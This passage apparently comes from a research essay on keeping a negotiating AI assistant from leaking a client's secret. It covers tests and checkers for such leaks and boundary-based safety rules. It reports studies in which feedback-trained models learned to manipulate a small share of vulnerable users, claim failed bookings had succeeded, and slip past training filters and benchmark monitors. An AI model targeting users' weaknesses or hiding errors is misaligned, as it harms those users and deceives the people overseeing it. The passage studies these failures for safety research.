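Prompt Detective instead compares the average embedding of each group, and those averages differ in this example. Its original purpose is to find out whether a service is using a known system prompt. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes the method and adapts it to look for ideological bias. A buyer could use it for its original purpose by hiring the assistant herself with each brief and checking whether the seller's replies match either set of replies.

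The test must check whether a guesser does better or worse than chance. Holtzman and West told models to actively hide a secret word, and most of them revealed the word by avoiding it. A test that checked only for better-than-chance guessing would have passed all of these models.

Two briefs can't differ only in h, because the wording must change to mention a rival offer. Any rewording may shift a model's replies slightly, so a strict test with enough runs will nearly always find a difference. *Testing for LLM response differences* (2025) widens the null hypothesis so that the effects of rewordings the user considers irrelevant don't count. For secrecy, it seems safer to write each version of the brief in many ways, draw the wording at random, and compare the two mixtures, since the buyer doesn't know how the client phrased the brief.

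The tester also may not know which feature of the text to measure. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses one language model to describe in words how two sets of replies differ. It then checks the description on held-out replies, with a statistical correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. This method could find a habit nobody had thought of, provided the habit can be put into words. A classifier trained on one particular model can detect more. In one case, such a classifier picked up memories that a judge reading the same text missed.

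A failed search shows only that the tester's method did not find dependence on the secret. Fairoze and colleagues describe their measurements as lower bounds because they saw only sampled text, and an attacker with access to the model's probabilities could extract more. GPT-5.4 nano would have passed a test on its lists of two-digit numbers but failed one on the length of its ordinary replies.

### Exact and statistical checkers

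If a system is small enough to write down in full, one can calculate the probabilities. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) studies requirements that compare the probabilities of events, such as whether a system reaches a given state equally often from two starting points. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, models actions with random results.) Checking probabilistic hyperproperties is undecidable in general, but many of these comparisons can be checked in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the model. Once the policy is fixed, one can calculate each probability separately on the original model, without making copies of it.

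"The assistant sends A equally often for both kinds of client" is a requirement of this type. If a buyer sees the whole conversation, the requirement must include one equality for every conversation that could occur. Finding a policy that hides the starting point is also harder than checking one. Finding a single policy that reaches a target equally often from any number of starting points is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

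Requiring exact equality may be too strict. Gerlach and colleagues consider John von Neumann's way of getting a fair coin from a biased one: toss twice, keep the first result if the two differ, and otherwise start again. If the chance of heads can drift between 0.59 and 0.61 from toss to toss, the two outcomes are no longer exactly equally likely. They verify that the two probabilities stay within 0.1 of each other, and the worst case is about 52% against 48%. A tolerance of 0.1 may be fine for a coin, but as a standard of secrecy it would accept an assistant whose habit a buyer could infer from about 270 replies.

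*Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (Ahmadian and Torfah, 2026) estimates such quantities by sampling. Its logic can express probabilistic noninterference as the largest difference in output probability between any two runs with the same public inputs. The largest difference matters because an assistant's output may depend on the secret only after one unusual message, which an average over ordinary messages would hide.

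The tool treats the system as a black box, and for every run it samples in search of the worst case, it needs a separate batch of further runs. Estimating the anonymity offered by a small message-mixing network took 134,000 samples and 0.4 seconds. Estimating how much a simulated 16-bit chip reveals through its power use took 341 million samples and about 23 minutes. The second estimate was 21.23 millivolts, against a true value of 22.0 and a tolerance of 4. Samples from a simulator are nearly free, but 341 million replies from Opus, at the same price as before, would cost about $4.6 million.

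Even then, the test can miss violations rarer than the tolerance. In some test cases with rare violations, Ahmadian and Torfah's tool accepted systems that an exact checker correctly rejected.

### Which secrets can a tester vary?

The paired test needs a list of alternatives to substitute for the secret. Fairoze and colleagues could draw their codes at random because a code is a number of known length. This relies on their stated assumptions that the attacker knows the length and that the model's instructions name the value to protect.

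A client's brief has no such list. The tester can ask whether the replies depend on a rival offer, a divorce or a debt, but she has to think of each question first. Even 20 yes-or-no facts give more than a million possible briefs. Testing the facts one by one takes fewer tests, but it can miss combinations. Suppose an assistant sends reply A when exactly one of two facts is true. If the tester varies the first fact and draws the second at random, she will see A half the time whether the first is true or false. To detect the dependence, she has to hold the second fact fixed, and then her result applies only to that value of the second fact.

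The paired test changes the secret h while holding the rest of the brief fixed, so it doesn't detect leaks through other details that are correlated with h. For example, if a client's deadline is correlated with having a rival offer, an assistant that responds to the deadline can pass the test and still hint at the offer.

### After further training

Every refinement preserves observational determinism, but a policy that passes a test for it is not guaranteed to pass again after some harmless extra training. Fine-tuning selects a new policy, which may do things that the tested policy never did. Results about refinement don't apply, because they cover only changes that remove behaviours.

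In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on 3,000 office-assistant conversations that contained no privacy violations. In these conversations, the assistant decided for itself which of the user's files and emails to use. The models' accuracy on PrivacyLens, a test of whether a model shares information appropriately, fell by an average of 70.2% relative to its starting value. Training on the same requests, but with an assistant that asked before opening anything, changed the accuracy by less than 1.5%.

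Training on ordinary data also did damage. Conversations about emotional situations lowered two models' accuracy by 24.3% and 20.4%, and customer-service conversations lowered it by 17.1% and 18.9%, while school mathematics problems had almost no effect. Scores on a safety test changed by at most 2% after training on the emotional and customer-service data, so someone who reran only that test would have missed the damage.

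Goel and colleagues measured open disclosure, which a reviewer could see in a transcript, so their results don't show that further training makes a model's choice among permitted replies depend on a secret. The comparison of OLMo's training stages is still the more direct evidence, but it covers only one model.

Developers can watch for changes in a model with less work than repeating every test. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) checks a modified model prompt by prompt, with a tolerance that the user sets. The test detected changes in toxicity and translation quality with hundreds of prompts. *You've Changed* (2025) compares the distributions of linguistic features in a model's text before and after a suspected change.

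Such monitors can miss a new dependence on the secret. Suppose further training turns the coin-tosser into the assistant with the habit. If half the clients have rival offers, both assistants send A half the time overall, so a monitor that compares overall frequencies will detect no difference. The developers would therefore have to repeat the paired test after every round of training. The split assistant would need less retesting, unless they train the writer on that client's own file.

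## Can a rule of respecting others' boundaries survive optimisation?

The negotiating assistant has to keep one secret from one buyer. Some AI safety researchers want a much broader rule, that an AI system should respect the boundaries of everyone it affects. Under this rule, information shouldn't flow out across a person's boundary (exfiltration), and influence shouldn't flow in across it (infiltration). Like the rule "send A or B", this one would permit nearly every polite message, and training would determine who gets which message.

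### A boundary between a person and the rest of the world

Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) gives the idea a mathematical form. By a boundary he means an approximate causal separation between regions of the world. Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, lists his examples, which include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence and a national border. Critch splits the state of the world at each time step t into four variables:

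- V, the "viscera", is everything inside the system, such as a person's thoughts and organs.
- A, the active boundary, is what the inside mostly controls, such as her speech and movements.
- P, the passive boundary, is what the outside mostly controls, such as the light that reaches her eyes.
- E, the environment, is everything else.

Together, A and P should form a Markov blanket, which is a set of variables that screens off one part of the world from another. Somebody who knows the values of the blanket learns nothing more about one side by looking at the other. Real boundaries do this only approximately, so Critch measures how far they fall short:

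Infil(φ) = Agg_t I( (V_{t+1}, A_{t+1}) ; E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t )

Exfil(φ) = Agg_t I( (P_{t+1}, E_{t+1}) ; V_t | A_t, P_t, E_t )

Here I(X ; Y | Z) is the information X carries about Y for someone who already knows Z. The distribution φ gives the probability of each possible history of the world, and Agg combines the values across time steps, for instance by taking their average or maximum.

Infiltration is therefore how much the environment helps predict what a person will think and do next, beyond what can be predicted from her present state and what she senses. Suppose a coin toss decides whether somebody slips a tasteless sedative into the buyer's tea, and a moment later she is drowsy if and only if the sedative was there. Infiltration is then one bit. If the coin instead decides whether she sees a "Please sit down" sign, infiltration is zero because the influence passes through her eyes.

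By these definitions, infiltration is zero if a decision rule that looks only at V, A and P describes the system's behaviour perfectly. Critch also suggests that many kinds of living systems would tend to develop norms of respecting boundaries, because boundaries are easier to agree on than individual preferences. He calls this speculation but thinks there is a theorem to find.

### From a definition to a safety rule

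Chris Lakin, who also writes as Chipmonk, turned the definition into a rule. His *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket, and treats exfiltration as a matter of privacy. His *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* (2024) proposes that an agent's safety might largely consist of preserving its membrane. A system could then keep people safe without working out what they want. Lakin presents this as a minimum, since it would not bring anyone good outcomes, and he doesn't claim it covers all of safety.

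The researcher known as davidad includes boundaries in a larger plan, the Open Agency Architecture. Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) collects his statements. The architecture would keep very capable AI systems in a box and take from them only plans for bounded tasks, after checking that each plan meets safety criteria. One criterion is that the plan doesn't violate the natural boundaries of humans. The architecture depends on what davidad calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, which holds that possible futures have some features people can understand, such that keeping them all near zero is feasible and makes existential safety very likely.

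Nobody has proved the hypothesis or tested it at scale. It is deliberately modest, and according to a summary of the plan in the compilation, such a system could protect people from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer, because cancer grows inside the blanket.

### Can anyone find the blanket?

Abram Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, objects that the mathematics doesn't fit anything that moves, an argument he credits to Sam Eisenstat. A Markov blanket is usually a fixed set of nodes in a graph of causes and effects. If each node stands for a place at a particular time, it is easy to pick out the nodes that surround somebody who sits still. But if she turns left or right depending on a traffic light, no fixed set of nodes surrounds only her on both routes.

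Anyone who draws a graph with a single node for "the buyer", wherever she goes, has already found her and doesn't need a Markov blanket to locate her.

Demski first marked the post "no longer endorsed", and the title now ends "Unless they're non-causal; see comments." He changed his mind because the researcher John Wentworth pointed out in a comment that a blanket can be any collection of variables that makes the inside and the outside independent, not just a set of nodes. "The temperature of her skin" is such a variable wherever her skin is. Demski now says his argument wrongly assumed that the blanket had to relate neatly to a causal model.

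The wider notion may make it harder to distinguish perceptions from actions, as Critch wants to do. Demski doubts that the difference is easy to recover once the variables have no connection to a causal graph. Scott Garrabrant, whose work on agents Critch draws on, praised Critch's post but wanted boundaries to be features of the world instead of sets of nodes. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* makes a related complaint in the philosophy of biology. It says that writers on the free energy principle, a theory of how living things maintain themselves, confuse blankets as a tool for statistical inference with blankets as physical borders.

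This dispute matters little for the sale of the flat, because the buyer and the assistant exchange only messages and we can list the variables. An AI system that had to find all the people in its model of the world would need the dispute settled.

### What passes through an intact boundary

Even with the variables settled, Critch's two quantities are zero in the cases that matter here. If the client and his assistant are treated as one system, the rival offer h belongs to V, the reply belongs to A, and the buyer belongs to E. Exfiltration counts only information that reaches the buyer without passing through A, so it is zero even for the assistant with the habit, which reveals the whole secret. If the assistant is treated as part of the environment instead, exfiltration is still zero, because the client told it about the offer himself.

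As Critch intended, the definition distinguishes telling people something from having them read one's mind. But a choice that depends on a secret leaks that secret through the channel the definition treats as legitimate.

The inward direction has the same gap. Suppose some buyers have a hidden weakness, w = 1, which makes them hurry and overpay when somebody mentions a date. Other buyers, with w = 0, find a date slightly annoying. The assistant may send either of two messages, both true and polite:

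- Message C is "Please let us know what you decide."
- Message D is "Please let us know by Friday if you can."

Suppose sending D raises the price by 4,000 with a buyer who hurries and lowers it by 400 with any other buyer, and that 2% of buyers hurry. An assistant that treats everyone alike does best by always sending C, since sending D to everyone would lose an average of 312 per sale. An assistant that can tell the buyers apart sends D only to those who hurry, and gains an average of 80 per sale. This is the earlier result that an informed choice never earns less, with the buyer's weakness in place of the client's secret. Infiltration is still zero, because the message reaches the buyer through her eyes and she responds according to her own tendencies.

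Knowing that an attacker can only come in through the senses helps little, as a commenter on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* objected.

In the comments on Lakin's 2024 post, davidad answered a list of test cases using a somewhat different criterion. He wrote that something pierces a boundary if it makes an abstract model of that boundary predict worse than it otherwise would. Ordinary speech doesn't do this, but walling somebody into her house with concrete probably does, because people can normally walk out into the street. Offering somebody a bad trade that she will accept because of an advertisement she just saw is "definitely not" a violation, provided that whoever offers it did not corrupt her tendencies.

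By that standard, sending D to the buyer who hurries is fine, since a good model of her already includes the hurrying. davidad answered "maybe" on whether one may show her the advertisement oneself, and he called this a weak point of the concept. He suggested two additions. One would stop autonomous superhuman systems from sending people any meaningful messages, which would also prevent the assistant from negotiating. The other was a criterion for deception, which would require a model of what people believe.

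### Models that learned whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training would find such weaknesses. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model already trained for safety, and trained it further to earn good ratings from users. Language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers used the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones, then repeated the process with the updated model.

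In one of their four settings, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drinking, gambling or theft. "Gameable" users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, while the others rewarded sound advice. Each user came with a short profile, which for gameable users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them and to behave properly with everybody else.

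Those profiles made it almost explicit whom to target, so the researchers varied the clue. In one variant, the profiles differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, and the model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the gullible profiles. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more cautious.

In another variant, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the model could distinguish them only by their later messages. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of conversations with other users. This limits the defence of denying a policy the secret, because developers can keep the client's brief from the writer, but the buyer reveals her weakness in the messages the writer must answer.

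The 20% also means that the model was often wrong, and how much reward its mistakes lose depends on how rare gameable users are. If harmful encouragement gains as much reward with a gameable user as it loses with any other user, it raises expected reward only when the model is more than 50% sure that the user is gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, the model needs evidence more than 49 times as likely to come from a gameable user as from another. Williams and colleagues ran these variants with equal numbers of gameable and other users, and they expect the rates to change with the mixture.

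Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the users were simulated and that some features of the settings were unrealistic. They argue that the result needs only a small minority of real people who rate harmful replies highly. Similar harmful behaviour emerged when they trained Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. But much of what the therapy model said would break any rule of conduct. It told one user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, that taking medicine from work to sell was more like a temporary loan. The experiment therefore demonstrates targeting more clearly than it demonstrates harm within the rules.

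### A list of forbidden acts

The simplest way to specify respect for boundaries is to list forbidden acts: lying, threatening, insulting, and passing on what people said in confidence. These rules are trace properties, so they survive every refinement. They also require little knowledge, since nobody needs to know how common rival offers are, which buyers are in a hurry, or where a person's Markov blanket lies.

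Somebody has to think of each harmful act, and the commenters under Lakin's post easily found omissions, such as destroying all of a person's food without touching her, or harming somebody she loves without telling her. The rule could also forbid helpful acts. A commenter on the compilation mentioned surgeons, who cut through a boundary for the patient's good.

The two pairs of messages show why a longer list wouldn't be enough. No reviewer can check a rule such as "Don't exploit weaknesses" against one transcript. Message D is an ordinary request if every buyer gets it, but it exploits a buyer's weakness if the assistant chose it because of that weakness and would otherwise have sent her C. An optimiser that chooses between A and B according to h, and between C and D according to w, still satisfies the letter of the list.

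In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, a user asked a chatbot to make a reservation, but the booking tool always failed, out of the user's sight. Trained on ratings alone, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had a second model check every conversation and discard the harmful ones before training, and explicitly told it that hiding errors from the user was deception. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them, a tactic that seems harder to detect.

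They tried four versions of this filter. One used a general instruction to look for harm, another a set of written principles, and a third a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. The fourth kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations from the training data, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from only the borderline cases that the filter classified as harmless. Mixing in safety training data helped little, even when it made up three quarters of the total.

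A filter on training data is weaker than a ban on the finished system. A shield in front of the chatbot would have blocked the worst replies but let the discouraging remarks through.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) goes further than filtering by using reinforcement learning over whole conversations to reduce deception. In one of its four tasks, a seller has to persuade a buyer to come to a viewing, which is close to the sale of the flat. This kind of training should help against lies about bookings. It is unclear whether it would affect a choice between two true messages, which would depend on whether the measure of deception took into account which buyers got which message.

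### A limit on information, measured on the trained policy

The second way to write the rule is as a numerical limit. For the outward direction, the developers require that the assistant's replies carry at most ε bits about h beyond what the public conversation reveals. For the inward direction, they set the same limit on what its messages carry about w. Critch's quantities have this form, but the limit has to apply to what passes through the boundary as well as to what goes around it.

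Refinement doesn't preserve such a limit, since the assistant with the habit is a refinement of the coin-tosser. Developers therefore have to measure the leak again after every change. To apply the limit, they also have to know who the agents are, what is secret, and how likely each state of the world is.

An optimiser can get around the last requirement. The assistant with the habit always reveals h, but the average information in its first reply depends on how many clients have a rival offer. It is 1 bit if half of them do, 0.47 if a tenth do, and 0.08 if one in a hundred does. An assistant could therefore meet a limit of 0.1 bit while exposing every client with a rival offer, as long as such clients are rare. Similarly, the messages of the assistant that sends D only to the 2% of buyers who hurry carry just 0.14 bit about w.

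Developers can fix this by requiring each message to be about equally likely for both kinds of person, however common each kind is. Averaging over time steps creates a second gap, because a limit of 0.005 bit per message, averaged over 200 messages, allows the assistant to reveal all of h in one of them. Critch's definition also allows taking the maximum over steps, which closes this gap.

Population averages also missed harmful behaviour in practice. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity on their trained models. The therapy model that had learned to target 2% of users scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety data improved some models' scores, but those models were still harmful in therapy conversations. The researchers conclude that developers may have to inspect outputs on the kind of input the model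 saw in training, which outsiders usually can't do.

It is harder to decide which influences on the assistant's choices to count. An assistant should respond to how a buyer writes, for example by giving her short answers or more time if she asks for them. Williams and colleagues describe personalisation and this sort of hidden harmful behaviour as two sides of the same coin. A limit on all dependence would forbid both, and a limit on dependence on w alone requires someone to name w in advance. The buyer may not know she has such a weakness, and the model may instead rely on some harmless detail that happens to correlate with it, as in the red and blue profiles.

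*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends work published with Google's Gemini 3 Pro and tests models on people instead of simulated users. Its experiments cover public policy, finance and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, and participants' decisions have real stakes. It measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behaviour change, and it looks for links between particular tactics and outcomes. Testing for targeting would also require comparing people who differ in the weakness but are otherwise alike.

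### Only through channels the other person accepts

Critch's discussion of boundary crossings suggests a third version of the rule, under which a system may influence somebody only through channels that person accepts. He imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open up to exchange DNA. Material crosses both boundaries, but neither organism violates the other's, because each opened according to its own decision rule.

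Whether the rule survives refinement depends on what she accepts. If she accepts a channel, such as messages about the flat, one can check each conversation separately, so the rule is a trace property and every refinement preserves it. The rule also permits the assistant to send her D because she hurries, since D is a message about the flat.

If she accepts a way of choosing messages, the rule is stronger, and refinement can break it. She might be happy with an assistant that chooses between C and D without regard to her temperament, and she may imagine such an assistant when she reads the specification "C or D". But the specification also allows the assistant that exploits her, so her consent to it doesn't extend to its refinements. Her consent would extend to them if, as in pop-refinement, she accepted a list of complete policies. The developers would then need to know what each person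 would accept if she understood how the policy works.

An optimiser can satisfy the letter of this rule by getting people to accept. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the gameable users were pleased with what they got. Their ratings were a form of acceptance, and the training reward consisted only of such ratings. A system that must ask permission can also choose among polite wordings of the request according to w.

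One commenter under Lakin's 2024 post raised the same difficulty for cells. Viruses often get in because the cell lets them in, as it does nutrients, and the commenter couldn't see how to tell the two cases apart without referring to what the cell would prefer. Critch and Lakin turned to boundaries partly to avoid relying on preferences.

What some people accept can also affect others. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studied attackers with no special access, who can only rate a model's existing answers. A small number of malicious ratings was enough to make the model give false information, even to users who had rated nothing. The developers had accepted that ratings would influence the model, and each rating was one that an ordinary user might give.
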